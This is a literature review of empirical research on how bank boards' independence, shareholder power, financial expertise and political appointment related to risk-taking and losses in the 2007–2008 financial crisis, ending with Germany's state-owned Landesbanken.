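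A chief executive with most of his wealth in one bank is unlikely to gamble deliberately at creditors' expense, which complicates the risk-shifting account. Risk-shifting and honest error could still both have played a part, because guarantees let banks borrow cheaply for strategies that managers sincerely thought were safe. The two explanations have different implications for reform, though. Directors who understood mortgage securities might have corrected a mistake, but they might have approved a deliberate gamble on behalf of shareholders.

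### Luck and business models

Luck probably doesn't fully explain why some banks lost heavily. The crisis began in American housing, and a different shock would have hurt other banks. But Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and Stulz found that a large bank's return in the 1998 financial crisis predicted its return ten years later almost one for one. Banks that did badly both times had fragile funding.

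This persistence creates a different problem for the claim that boards caused the losses. A bank that trades heavily in securities and borrows from the money markets may also attract large investors who ask for a board that scores well. The bank's business would then explain both the board's score and the bank's losses.

Beltratti and Stulz argue that banks could hardly have chosen their boards before 2007 in anticipation of the crisis. This is a good answer to the worry that losses shaped boards, but a bank's business model could still have shaped both its board and its losses. They accounted for size, deposits, loans and capital, but had no figures for the parts of the business that mattered most in 2007, which were subprime exposure and the off-balance-sheet vehicles through which many banks had invested.

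Ferreira and colleagues found that a one-point increase in a bank's insulation score between 2003 and 2006 was associated with a 13-percentage-point lower chance of a bailout. A business model that had stayed the same since 1998 would not produce that pattern. However, there were only 21 increases and 23 decreases in the scores over the period, and a bank that rewrites its bylaws may also be changing its strategy.

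The studies share some of these weaknesses, and several use the same governance data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. But the findings on ownership and bailouts come from other data, and they also link shareholders' power to risk or failure. Taken together, all these findings make it hard to argue that banks failed because boards neglected shareholders. They moderately support the stronger claim that serving shareholders more closely made banks riskier.

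### How much of this concerns independence

A bank scores higher on the board index for having independent directors, but also for many other features. A bank with only an average share of independent directors could score well because of its committees or transparency. The relation between the index and losses therefore cannot show what would happen if a bank replaced two insiders with two outsiders and changed nothing else.

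Anginer and colleagues examined independence separately and found no significant relation with any of four accounting measures of capital. A fifth measure, based on share prices, was slightly higher at banks with more independent boards. That could mean these banks had more capital, or only that investors valued them more highly. Where public finances were strong, banks with more independent boards had lower capital on two of the measures, which is consistent with risk-shifting, but the researchers call this evidence inconclusive.

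The bailout study also distinguishes board independence from shareholder power. Nearly three-quarters of the directors at its banks were independent, and shareholder power still predicted bailouts after the researchers accounted for differences in that share. Shareholders may be unable to remove a board for two years even if almost all its members are outsiders. Those directors are independent of the managers but face less pressure to take the risks shareholders want.

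In *Boards of Banks*, Ferreira and colleagues found that characteristics of the country explained most of the variation in bank boards' independence. Comparisons across countries may therefore reflect differences in laws, housing markets or supervisors, but studying a single country leaves much less variation in independence to compare.

After the crash, the IMF (2014) still recommended that bank boards be independent of management, and suggested that policymakers examine the merits and drawbacks of giving creditors representation on them. Unlike independence from management, creditor representation would change the board's mandate. To find out whether independent directors affected losses, researchers need to measure independence on its own, as a study of 296 financial firms did.

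## Independent boards and losses at 296 financial firms

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, measured board independence separately from other features of governance and found that financial firms with more independent boards had worse share returns in the crisis. They concluded that returns were worse because independent boards raised more new capital during the crisis, which cost shareholders money and made creditors safer. Other researchers often cite the result as a sign that independent directors allowed or even encouraged dangerous risks, but Erkens and colleagues tested that explanation and found no clear support for it.

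### The firms and their returns

Erkens and colleagues began with 4,766 listed financial firms and kept those with more than $10 billion in assets and enough data on directors, owners and returns. This left 177 banks, 100 insurers and 19 brokerages in 30 countries, including 125 firms in the United States. They measured boards and ownership in December 2006 and followed share returns from January 2007 to September 2008, or until a firm left the stock exchange. They stopped in September because governments began their largest rescues in October, and new accounting rules that month let some firms avoid reporting losses. The average return over this period was −29%.

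The study counts every non-executive director (anyone who is not a full-time employee) as independent. By this definition, 82% of the average firm's directors were independent. The main estimate compares firms within the same country and adjusts for industry, size, borrowing and the share return in 2006. The coefficient on independence is −0.40, so a proportion of independent directors ten percentage points higher (slightly more than one director on a board of 13) went with a return about four points lower.

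The estimate stayed between −0.31 and −0.44 when the researchers changed the dates of the crisis or accounted for other features of the board, such as its size. But boards explained little of the difference in returns between firms. Institutional ownership and the other controls explained 18% of the variation, and adding board independence and the presence of a large shareholder raised this to 19%.

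Institutional ownership, the share of the company held by mutual funds, pension funds and similar investors, also predicted worse returns. Returns were about three percentage points lower for each additional ten percentage points of institutional ownership. Having a shareholder with more than 10% of the votes made no clear difference.

### Risk before the crisis

If independent directors had pushed managers to take more risk, firms with more independent boards should have looked riskier before the crisis. Erkens and colleagues checked two measures of risk, the expected default frequency in December 2006 and the volatility of weekly share returns from 2004 to 2006. Firms with more institutional ownership were significantly riskier on both. An increase of ten percentage points in institutional ownership was associated with an expected default frequency about 14% higher. Board independence did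 not significantly predict either measure.

This fits the evidence that banks took more risk where shareholders had more power. Institutional investors can sell their shares or press managers for higher returns, while a non-executive director may have little reason to want either.

The estimates for board independence are too imprecise to rule out a modest increase or decrease in risk, so they don't show that independent directors had no effect. In the best estimate, a share of independent directors ten percentage points higher was associated with an expected default frequency about 5% higher, but the margin of error runs from about 14% lower to more than 25% higher. For volatility, the estimates for independence and institutional ownership both round to 0.01, but only the estimate for institutional ownership is precise enough to be statistically significant.

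Both measures also rely on share prices, which can remain stable while risks grow, so they could have missed risks that independent boards had approved. Still, they were sensitive enough to detect a difference between firms with more and less institutional ownership.

### Why new shares cost the old shareholders

A bank that sells new shares during a crisis gains a cushion against further losses, but much of the benefit can go to its creditors. Suppose a bank owes 100 and its assets will be worth either 120 or 80, with equal probability. Creditors will receive either 100 or 80, an average of 90, and shareholders will receive either 20 or nothing, an average of 10.

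The bank now sells new shares for 10 and keeps the cash, so its assets will be worth 130 or 90. The creditors' average payoff rises to 95, and the average for all shareholders combined is 15. The new investors paid 10 and will insist on shares worth 10, which leaves the existing shareholders with 5, or 5 less than before. That 5 has gone to the creditors, and the bank as a whole has lost nothing.

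Shareholders therefore have a reason to resist issuing new shares just when the bank most needs capital. Becht and colleagues give the example of Lehman Brothers. Its chief executive, Richard Fuld, had ample opportunity to raise capital in the year before the bankruptcy, but he waited until June 2008 and then raised too little. In late 2011 the European Banking Authority found that 31 banks were short of capital by a total of €115 billion. Most of them shrank, sold assets or cut dividends instead of issuing shares.

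Erkens and colleagues looked for this transfer in the three days around each firm's announcement of a share issue. Share prices fell by an average of 2.3% relative to the wider market. The price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, fell by about 4 basis points (0.04 percentage points), making it about $4,000 a year cheaper to insure $10 million of a firm's debt.

A share issue may also lower the share price because investors take it as a sign of further losses. But bad news alone should have made default insurance more expensive. The price of that insurance fell, which suggests that the extra protection for creditors outweighed the bad news.

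### Which firms raised capital

Of the 296 firms, 57 raised equity during the crisis, raising an average of about 2% of their assets. Firms with more independent boards raised significantly more. This may be partly because their boards insisted on reporting losses promptly. A reported loss lowers a bank's capital ratio and may force it to find new funds. But the relation remained after the researchers accounted for write-downs, so independent directors may also have had other reasons for wanting to avoid bankruptcy. One, which CFO magazine reported from an unpublished draft of the study, is that a bankruptcy hurts directors' chances of being invited onto other boards.

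Erkens and colleagues cite Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach's suggestion that a board's independence matters mainly for rare decisions. Selling new shares in a crisis is one such decision, while most of a bank's risks build up through thousands of loans and trades that its directors never see. This could explain how boards mattered during the crisis without having had much influence on risk beforehand.

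When Erkens and colleagues removed the 57 firms that had raised equity, the coefficient on independence shrank from −0.40 to −0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. The coefficient on institutional ownership hardly changed, from −0.31 to −0.32. They conclude that raising equity explains the link between independence and poor returns, while earlier risk-taking explains the link between institutional ownership and poor returns.

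The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Among the remaining 239 firms, the margin of error for the independence estimate runs from about −0.57 to +0.35, which includes the original −0.40. Firms that raise capital in a crisis have often already lost a lot, so excluding them removes many bad results, whether the new shares or earlier losses caused them.

The 2.3% fall in share prices at the announcements is also too small to explain the whole result. Even if ten points more independence always led a firm to raise capital it would not otherwise have raised, the fall would account for little more than half of the four-point gap in returns. In fact, fewer than one firm in five raised any capital. Share prices may have fallen earlier, when investors first expected an issue, but the study does not measure that.

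Firms with more institutional ownership also raised more equity, even though shareholders are expected to resist it. Perhaps these firms had taken more risk and needed the money. The same could be true of some firms with independent boards, so their share issues may reflect greater need as well as greater caution.

### Survival

To test whether the new capital helped, Erkens and colleagues matched each of the 57 firms with one that had not raised equity but had a similar share return up to the announcement. During the crisis, one of the firms that raised equity (about 2%) left the stock exchange, compared with six of the others (11%). This is weak evidence because the numbers are so small. Firms also leave an exchange when another company buys them, which need not mean that they failed.

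The firms that raised equity did not earn better returns afterward. From the announcement to the end of 2009, they lost 44% on average and the matched firms lost 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Erkens and colleagues suggest that government rescues may have helped weaker firms catch up. Survival matters more to creditors and taxpayers than these returns.

### Loose definitions and early losses

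A non-executive director can be a former manager, a representative of a controlling family or a banker who does business with the firm. Ferreira and colleagues used the same database of directors but counted only non-executives whose title included the word "independent". By their measure, the share of independent directors in 2006 was 52 percentage points lower at French banks than at similar US banks, and 41 points lower at Swiss banks. Erkens and colleagues report average shares of 85% for France, 93% for Switzerland and 85% for the United States.

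Comparing firms within each country removes much of this distortion, but it can't separate a firm's truly independent directors from the rest. The study is therefore better evidence about outside directors in general than about directors without ties to the managers. The loose measure may also have hidden a positive or negative relation between board independence and earlier risk.

As with shareholder-friendly boards, the losses at firms with more independent boards may partly reflect earlier reporting. These firms reported larger write-downs, possibly in part because their boards allowed less delay. Firms had room to delay write-downs. In the first quarter of 2008, for example, Lehman reduced the value of its commercial mortgage portfolio by only 3%, while an index of similar bonds fell by 10%.

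Extending the return period to December 2008 partly tests whether early reporting explains the result, because it gives slower firms more time to report their losses. The coefficient on independence was −0.31 for returns from July 2007 to September 2008 and −0.44 for returns from July 2007 to December 2008, so the gap grew. But since October, firms using international accounting standards had been able to put off some write-downs, so early reporting could still explain part of the result.

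### How others have cited the study

According to CFO, the unpublished draft concluded that the findings "cast doubt" on whether more monitoring by outside directors would make future crises less severe. In the published version, Erkens and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to guide reform and did not ask how much risk or new capital would have been best. Responding to the draft, Mark Grothe, an analyst at the governance firm Glass Lewis, objected that the largest companies probably had both the most independent directors and the most toxic assets. The study adjusts for size, but it does not directly measure which assets each firm had bought.

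In *Why Bank Governance is Different* (2011), Becht, Bolton and Röell cited a 2010 version of the study as evidence that banks with "tougher boards" had larger losses, but they did not mention the share issues. In 2026 the same three researchers wrote that independence "appears to have provided no protection against excessive risk-taking" and may have made it easier, because independent boards responded more to shareholders' demands for higher returns.

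The first part of that claim is compatible with the study, which found no sign that firms with independent boards were safer before the crisis. The second part fits the test results poorly, because independence did not significantly predict earlier risk, and boards that were simply doing what shareholders wanted would have been reluctant to issue shares at crisis prices. Becht and colleagues describe reluctance to issue new equity as an important form of risk-shifting, and by that standard the more independent boards did less risk-shifting.

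The survey *Corporate governance of banks* (de Haan and Vlahu, 2013) describes the tests more accurately and notes that the relation with returns disappears when the firms that raised equity are excluded. But it also states that higher risk-taking did not cause the worse returns, and the estimate is too imprecise to establish that. Evidence from the United States makes that claim somewhat more plausible, since Minton and colleagues found that firms with more independent boards had lower market-based risk before the crisis.

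Later evidence on bailouts is less favourable to independent boards. Vallascas, Mollah and Keasey (2018) studied 262 large banks in 45 countries in *Does the Impact of Board Independence on Large Bank Risks Change After...*. Banks with more independent boards at the end of 2006 were more likely to receive a bailout and received more public money relative to their assets. One would expect the opposite if independent directors had protected creditors well enough by raising private capital. But a bailout is an imperfect sign of weakness, because some fairly healthy banks accepted government capital when it was cheap.

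Vallascas and colleagues also followed the banks until 2014. After 2009, greater board independence was associated with higher capital and less volatile earnings, but only at banks that governments had rescued. Regulators and the press watched these banks more closely, which may have changed how their independent directors saw their role. At the other large banks, independence still made no clear difference to risk.

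## Independence and financial expertise on US bank boards

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse in it. In an earlier draft, however, using much the same data, they found less risk at banks with more independent boards. The result on expertise contradicts the many critics who concluded from boards like Lehman Brothers' that directors who understood finance would have kept the banks out of trouble. In 2007 Lehman's board included people from theatre, broadcasting and acting, but only one director who had worked in banking before, according to Ferreira and colleagues in *Boards of Banks*.

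### Who counted as an expert

The 2010 draft covers US commercial banks, savings institutions and investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets between 2003 and 2008. The sample ranged from 193 to 322 institutions a year, about three-quarters of them commercial banks. On average, independent directors made up 72% of the board in 2003 and 78% in 2008.

The researchers counted any finance job as financial expertise, but experts still made up an average of only 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008. More than a fifth of the institutions had no such experts.

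At the end of 2006, two of JPMorgan Chase's twelve independent directors were experts by this definition. One had run the retirement fund TIAA-CREF, and the other ran an investment company. The remaining ten included the president of a natural history museum, the head of a restaurant group and the retired head of Exxon Mobil.

Neither of the two experts was a commercial banker, as was typical in the sample. Commercial bankers made up 12% of the experts and investment bankers 6%, while 38% were executives of financial companies other than banks and 31% held finance jobs in non-financial companies. The measure therefore reflects familiarity with finance more than experience running a bank.

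The share of experts was almost uncorrelated with the share of independent directors (0.01), so the two relations can be estimated separately.

### Risk and capital before the crisis

Minton and colleagues measured risk by the volatility of daily share returns, and controlled for each institution's size, capital and board size and for whether it had a chief risk officer or a risk committee. Among the larger half of institutions in 2003–2006, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of experts among independent directors, or roughly one more expert in nine, was associated with volatility about 0.03 percentage points higher. A ten-point increase in the share of independent directors on the board was associated with volatility about 0.03 points lower. Both differences are small compared with the average volatility of 1.6% across all institutions.

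The evidence for expertise is stronger than the evidence for independence. At the larger institutions, the estimate for expertise is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the estimate for independence is significant only at the 10% level. Across institutions of all sizes, the independence estimate for 2003–2006 is not statistically significant after controlling for expertise, though the evidence is stronger when the crisis years are included.

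Older data also link independence to lower risk. *Strong boards, CEO power and bank risk-taking* (Pathan, 2009) studied 212 large US bank holding companies from 1997 to 2004. According to Minton and colleagues, it found lower share-price risk at banks with larger and more independent boards. It also found less risk where the chief executive had more control over the board's decisions. That fits the evidence that secure managers are cautious, but it is harder to reconcile with the view that independent directors make a bank safer by restraining a powerful chief executive.

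Independent directors might reduce risk because they listen to regulators and depositors as well as shareholders. Minton and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that outsiders hold more varied opinions than insiders and so reach less extreme decisions. Larger boards were also associated with lower volatility, which either explanation could account for. If compromise explains the result, a company could get the same caution from a large board of people who care only about shareholders.

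Among 104 larger commercial banks in 2006, a ten-percentage-point higher share of financial experts was associated with a Tier 1 capital ratio about 0.18 percentage points lower, while independence had no clear association with the ratio. Neither expertise nor independence predicted how much a bank lent against property. Minton and colleagues suggest that boards may be more involved in how a bank funds itself than in what it invests in.

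### Share returns before and during the crisis

Between January 2007 and December 2008, the banks' shares lost 40% on average. Among the larger banks, each additional ten points of financial expertise on the board was associated with a return 4.8 percentage points lower, or 3.8 points lower after accounting for property loans, mortgage securities and deposits. Across all the banks, there was no clear relation between expertise and returns after the same adjustment.

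The pattern was reversed before the crisis. In 2006, returns across all institutions were 1.3 points higher for each additional ten points of financial expertise on the board. Minton and colleagues infer that the experts supported risks that investors rewarded until the crisis.

The results do not fit that account perfectly. The extra risk and the heavier losses were concentrated at the larger institutions, but the higher returns in 2006 were not. The estimate for returns there was less than half as big and could easily be due to chance. In a 2011 summary of the research, Minton and colleagues call the evidence for better returns before the crisis weak, and report that returns over the whole period were significantly worse at banks with more experts. If the experts were acting for shareholders, the shareholders did badly, although the risks may still have been worth taking at the time.

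The results for independence show why returns are a poor measure of risk. After controlling for property loans and funding, the 2010 draft finds that institutions with more independent boards also had worse returns in the crisis, even though their shares had been slightly less volatile beforehand. These institutions were more likely to receive capital from the US Treasury as well. At the larger institutions, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of independent directors raised the probability by about 12 percentage points, while expertise made no clear difference. Minton and colleagues hesitate to treat this capital as a sign of weakness, partly because the government may have favoured banks with large, independent boards.

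### Three explanations for the link with expertise

Financial experts may understand better than other directors how much shareholders gain from risk when creditors and the government bear part of the losses. Banks with more of these experts have lower capital, which is consistent with this explanation.

This explanation doesn't depend on the few banks that were too big to fail. The median institution had about $3 billion in assets, so many of the "large" ones were small enough for a government to let fail. According to the 2011 summary, the results hold when the largest US banks are excluded. But insured deposits could give shareholders of smaller banks some of the same incentive.

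Experts may instead be more at ease with complicated products. A director who has traded mortgage securities may approve a position that would alarm a director who runs a museum. Expertise would then add risk even if the director had no wish to shift losses to anyone. Minton and colleagues don't test this explanation against the first in either the 2010 draft or the 2011 summary, and they leave the question to later research.

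The third explanation is selection, since banks that want more risk may be more likely to recruit experts. The 2010 draft predicts each bank's risk from its board the year before, but this helps only a little because a bank's appetite for risk may last for years. The researchers had no instrumental variable. Boards also changed too slowly for them to follow the same bank over time, so they compared different banks.

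Minton and colleagues looked for one form of selection, in which a powerful chief executive picks experts who will approve a risky strategy, and found no evidence of it. Shareholders or existing directors might still have recruited experts for the same reason, and a chief executive needs no special power to appoint people who suit the business. The researchers also concede that banks with a large appetite for risk might have done even worse without their experts. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that financial experts reliably made US banks safer before 2008, but it can't establish that experts made them riskier.

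### Experts who kept more capital

*Board Financial Expertise and the Capital Decisions of US Banks*, a later study by Gilani, Keasey and Vallascas, covered 572 listed banks between 2001 and 2014 and found the opposite for both independence and financial expertise. Banks aimed for more capital when their independent directors included more financial experts, and for less when the board as a whole was more independent.

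Banks rarely announce these targets, so the researchers inferred them. Their model assumes that a bank closes a fixed share of the gap between its actual and target capital each year:

*E*(this year) − *E*(last year) = λ × [*E*\* − *E*(last year)]

Here *E* is equity as a share of total assets, *E*\* is the target, and λ is the speed of adjustment. The target depends on the bank's board, its other characteristics and the year. The average speed was about 22% a year, so a bank with equity of 8% and a target of 10% would reach about 8.4% after one year and close about 63% of the gap after four.

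Replacing two non-expert independent directors with two independent financial experts raised a bank's estimated capital target by about 2.2 percentage points. The average target was 10%, so this seems a large effect for two directors. Banks with more experts on their boards also moved toward their targets faster when they were below them, and were more likely to do so by selling new shares. Banks with more independent boards moved more slowly when they were below target and faster when they were above it. According to Gilani and colleagues, the harm from replacing an insider with an independent director can be offset if the new director is a financial expert.

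Part of the disagreement may come from how financial expertise is defined. Gilani and colleagues count directors as experts if they have a relevant degree or qualification, such as an MBA or an accountancy certificate, even if they have never worked in finance. The choice of capital measure is a less likely reason, because the results are similar with a Tier 1 ratio.

The years covered may matter more. Many of the observations come from after the crisis, when regulators wanted banks to hold more capital, and the link between expertise and capital was stronger where supervision was stricter. The researchers tested this using differences in strictness among regional Federal Reserve banks, as well as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010's tighter rules for banks with at least $10 billion in assets. The link was also stronger when the experts currently worked in finance or sat on the boards of several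 financial companies, and so had more to lose if a bank failed.

These results suggest that experts use their knowledge differently depending on the pressures they face. Before 2008, an expert could help shareholders by running the bank with little capital. After 2010, an expert with a career in finance could be better off keeping supervisors satisfied. But a bank with more capital is not necessarily safer, and the study does not estimate the effect of expertise on total risk.

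Gilani and colleagues try harder to address selection than the earlier study did. They estimate targets partly from changes within each bank and use the supply of potential directors near a bank as an instrumental variable, although the local economy may also affect the bank's capital directly.

### Other countries and other kinds of experience

German cooperative banks are a useful test of the first explanation, because they face no threat of takeover and should be under less pressure to take risks for shareholders. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck studied the 200 largest of these banks from 2004 to 2009 in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (2015). Banks with more expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better.

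Froneberg and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the reason. They judged expertise by occupation, and entrepreneurs were the largest group of professionals on the boards. A successful local business owner may well underestimate the danger of lending to others. This explanation fits the idea that experts are too comfortable with risk better than the idea that they serve shareholders. It also has little bearing on directors with a career in finance. At Germany's largest banks, less expertise was associated with larger losses.

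*How do Board and Ownership Characteristics affect Bank Risk-Taking* covers 220 banks in 16 sub-Saharan African countries between 2007 and 2018. It uses nearly the same definition of an expert as Minton and colleagues but found the opposite of the US result. Banks with more independent financial experts took less risk, as did banks whose boards met more often. Government and foreign ownership were associated with more risk.

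The setting may explain this disagreement, though definitions cannot. Many of the African banks belonged to families, governments or foreign companies, and regulators were often weak. Where a dominant owner pushes a bank into bad loans, an independent expert may be the only board member able to see the problem and object to it. This explanation is a guess, however, and the study found that the relationships changed from one period to another.

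The same paper describes two more studies with conflicting results. Nicholas Apergis studied 41 British banks from 2001 to 2016 and found higher credit risk at those with more financial experts. Isabel Garcia-Sanchez and colleagues studied an international sample of 159 banks from 2004 to 2010 and found less risk at those with more financial experts.

Banking experience may differ from general financial expertise. In a 2009 paper on the credit crisis, Nuno Fernandes and Eliezer Fich measured the average number of years that a board's members had spent in banking. Froneberg and colleagues list the paper among the studies that link expertise to better performance. Minton and colleagues acknowledge that its results are very different from their own, and suggest that differences in the choice of banks, the adjustments and the measure of expertise all contributed. Better performance in one crisis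 is too little evidence to show that bankers who have lived through a property slump are more cautious than fund managers, though they may be.

### Does independence itself lower risk?

Later research gives less support to the finding that banks with independent boards had lower risk. Vallascas and colleagues followed 262 large banks over time, which controls for lasting differences between banks, such as a cautious culture. Before 2010, changes in a board's independence had no clear relation to any of four measures of risk, including volatility and tail risk. The lower risk at banks with independent boards in the earlier US studies may therefore reflect the kind of bank that chose such boards. Size may also help explain the different results, because the 262 banks were larger than most of those in the US studies, and in the 2010 draft the link between independence and risk was weaker at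 larger institutions.

Elsewhere, the results are mixed. Battaglia and Gallo studied 40 European banks from 2006 to 2010 and found that board independence, unlike other features of the board, did not affect a bank's contribution to risk in the financial system. De Vita and Luo (2017) found that greater board independence was associated with more risk. Capital requirements weakened this association, but stronger supervisors and scrutiny by private investors did not.

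Counting the studies on each side would not settle the question, partly because researchers sometimes misdescribe each other's results. *Independent directors' connectedness and bank risk-taking* (Amin, Mollah and colleagues, 2024) lists Erkens and colleagues' study of 296 financial firms among those that linked independent boards to more risk, but that study found no significant relation between board independence and risk before the crisis. The paper also lists Vallascas and colleagues, whose main finding was a shift towards lower risk after 2009.

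A meta-analysis, which pools the numerical results of many studies, is a better method. Addo (2019), in *Three Essays on Corporate Governance and Firm Risk-Taking & Performance Outcomes*, pooled 47 studies of bank boards and found that independence was related to performance, and that the strength of the relationship varied with a country's legal system, culture and investor protection. But the analysis concerns performance rather than risk-taking, and a bank can perform well because it is taking risks that have not yet gone wrong.

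Amin and colleagues examined whether it matters who a bank's independent directors know, using data on 424 listed US banks from 2000 to 2020. They treated two organizations as connected if they shared an independent director, and scored each bank on how many connections it had and how central it was in the network. Banks with better-connected independent directors had more bad loans and lower Z-scores, which indicate higher risk.

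To deal with selection, the researchers studied what happened after an independent director died. A bank does not choose when a director dies, so a change afterwards is less likely to reflect the bank's own plans. Banks tended to take less risk after the death of a well-connected director. This is some of the best available evidence that individual directors affect a bank's risk, though a death may also delay decisions while the board finds a successor.

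Amin and colleagues conclude that well-connected directors use their influence to encourage managers to take risks for shareholders. Such directors were associated with more risk where the board was powerful and the chief executive was not, but there was no clear association where the chief executive dominated. The researchers also tested whether connections matter because they bring in information, which should have made the effect stronger at banks that outsiders found hard to assess, but it was no stronger there.

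The finding is hard to reconcile with the results on capital. Gilani and colleagues found that experts with several board seats in finance favoured more capital, while Amin and colleagues found that banks with well-connected independent directors ran down their Tier 1 capital to lend. The two groups of directors differ, since a well-connected director may have ties to any kind of organization and need not know finance. Still, both studies cover listed US banks in largely the same years, so at least one of the explanations is probably incomplete.

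### Few bankers on bank boards

Since 2000, bank boards have become much more independent but have added few people who have worked in banking. In *Boards of Banks*, Ferreira and colleagues collected the career histories of 32,054 directors at 1,589 listed banks. At the median bank, 14% of outside directors had been a manager or executive at a bank. In 2020, the average share was 17% in the United States and 24% elsewhere.

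Regulation probably explains much of the difference between the two trends. In the sample of Minton and colleagues, the share of independent directors at US institutions rose from about 58% in 2001 to 72% in 2003. Between those years, new stock exchange rules and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law passed after a series of accounting scandals, required more independence. Among the banks that Ferreira and colleagues studied, the country where a bank was based accounted for 64% of the variation in independence in 2006 and 48% in 2019, but less than a tenth of the variation in banking experience. British and Swiss banks were well behind similar US banks in board independence in 2006 but had overtaken them by 2019.

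People with banking experience also seem to be scarce. Ferreira and colleagues found that directors with this experience held more board seats than other directors, especially at banks. Competition rules often prevent them from joining the boards of direct rivals. A strict definition of independence can also exclude some of the most knowledgeable candidates, because a bank's own former managers do not qualify.

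Ferreira and colleagues found slightly lower profits at banks with more experience on the board, though the estimates are imprecise. They suggest that banks in difficulty may seek out experienced directors. If so, comparing banks with and without them could make experience look harmful even where it helps.

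## Politically appointed boards at German state banks and Spanish savings banks

Germany's Landesbanken and Spain's cajas lost heavily in the crisis that began in 2007. German states and local savings banks owned most of the Landesbanken, the cajas had no owners, and politicians held many of the board seats in both systems. These losses are surprising if shareholders push banks to take more risk, because banks without private shareholders should then be safer, as American mutual thrifts generally were.

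### The Landesbanken and their guarantees

German states set up the Landesbanken to finance regional development and act as central institutions for the local savings banks (Sparkassen). Over time the Landesbanken became large commercial banks that lent and invested abroad. By 2008 they held 21% of German banking assets, but accounted for 43% of German banks' write-downs between January 2007 and May 2008.

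The Landesbanken had suffered large losses before the subprime crisis. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, report that their public owners put almost €9 billion of new capital into them between 1991 and 2005. WestLB, which belonged to the state, towns and savings banks of North Rhine-Westphalia, lost almost €4 billion in 2003. During the subprime crisis, its owners had to provide €5 billion in guarantees so that it could move €23 billion of risky business into a separate vehicle.

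The public owners had long been obliged to keep these banks in business and to answer directly for their debts, which let the banks borrow cheaply. After a challenge under European competition law, Germany agreed in 2001 to end the guarantees on new debt from 18 July 2005. The banks could still issue guaranteed bonds until then, and they issued many more of them. Dunkel (2015), in *Zehn Jahre ohne Gewährträgerhaftung*, recalls that nearly all the Landesbanken then changed their business models and that some of their mistakes led to dramatic losses.

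### Politicians and financiers on German boards

Hau and Thum collected biographical information on 593 supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks, 13 of which they counted as state-owned. The state-owned banks averaged 29 board members, including deputies, while the private banks averaged 13. German law reserves a third or half of the seats for workers' representatives, whose careers are hard to trace, so the main comparison covers only the owners' representatives.

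| Background of the owners' representatives | Private banks | State-owned banks |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians and senior officials | 6% | 48% |
| Had worked in a bank | 37% | 14% |
| Had worked in trading or investment | 37% | 10% |
| Had worked in US financial markets | 21% | 3% |
| Had held a top job in financial management | 34% | 12% |

The researchers scored each person on 14 yes-or-no indicators: three for education, six for financial experience and five for management experience. The owners' representatives at private banks met an average of 1.51 of the six financial indicators, compared with 0.39 at state-owned banks. The indicators overlap, which exaggerates some differences. For example, anyone who had worked in US financial markets since 1990 automatically met four of the six.

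Two of the indicators give directors credit for having worked at the bank they oversee, which can disqualify them as independent. About a tenth of the owners' representatives at private banks met each of these two indicators, but almost none at the state-owned banks did. In this respect, the state-owned banks' directors were more independent of the managers, even though they knew less about finance. Hau and Thum acknowledge that such ties could compromise independence, which they had no good way to measure.

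### Losses at 25 banks

Only 25 of the banks had usable figures for losses between January 2007 and September 2008. The losses averaged 1.70% of assets at the state-owned banks and 0.43% at the private ones.

One bank, IKB, accounts for much of that gap. It lost 10.2% of its assets, and without it the average for state-owned banks falls to about 0.9%. IKB is also a doubtful example of state ownership. Its largest shareholder, the state-owned bank KfW, held only 38% before the crisis. KfW raised its stake to 91% after the losses.

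Hau and Thum say in their introduction that state-owned banks' losses were three times those of private banks, but in their conclusion they say twice. The ratio depends on how they adjust for bank size. Their estimates imply that it is a little over three when they control for total assets, and about 2.3 when they control for Tier 1 capital.

Banks whose boards had more financial experience lost less relative to their assets. An increase of one standard deviation in the experience score was associated with losses about 37% lower. (Hau and Thum report 46% because they treat a difference in logarithms as a percentage.) Management experience and education had no clear relation to losses.

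State ownership on its own explained about 28% of the variation in losses relative to assets, while financial experience explained 15%. If state-owned banks did worse because their boards were inexperienced, the gap between state-owned and private banks should shrink after accounting for experience. The working paper does not test this directly because it has no estimate that includes both characteristics. With 25 banks and two closely related characteristics, such an estimate might not have separated their effects.

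### Political appointment as an instrument

A reckless chief executive might recruit directors who ask few questions. The board's inexperience would then result from the bank's risk-taking rather than cause it. To address this problem, Hau and Thum used two instrumental variables, the share of political appointees on the board and whether the state owned the bank. The chief executive controls neither, so an effect estimated using them cannot come from his choice of directors.

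The instruments also need to predict financial experience strongly, and they do not. In the first stage of the calculation, where the instruments are used to predict the board's experience, the F-statistic was between 3 and 4. A common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. The resulting estimates of the effect of experience are about twice as large as the simple ones and about half as precise. Hau and Thum found no significant difference between the two sets of estimates and took this as evidence that inexperience caused the losses. But with estimates this imprecise, the test could easily miss a large difference.

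State ownership and political appointment could also affect losses in ways unrelated to the board's competence. Politicians may want different things from a bank than private owners do, and state-owned banks had guarantees and did a different kind of business.

Political aims are the least convincing of these alternatives. Hau and Thum point out that politicians on Italian bank boards seem to have favoured lending where their party was strong, but a wish to please local voters would not lead a bank in Saxony to buy securities backed by American mortgages. Politicians might also want to protect the bank's employees, who would lose their jobs if it failed.

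Weak business models are harder to dismiss as an explanation. Between 1998 and 2006 the private banks earned about €200,000 a year per employee and the state-owned banks about €40,000, though profits varied so much that the difference is not statistically significant. A bank that earns little from ordinary lending has a reason to look for higher returns elsewhere. Hau and Thum argue that poor boards may have caused this weakness by choosing poor managers, and they found higher profits per employee at banks whose boards had more financial experience. But the Landesbanken also relied on cheap borrowing, which they were about to lose.

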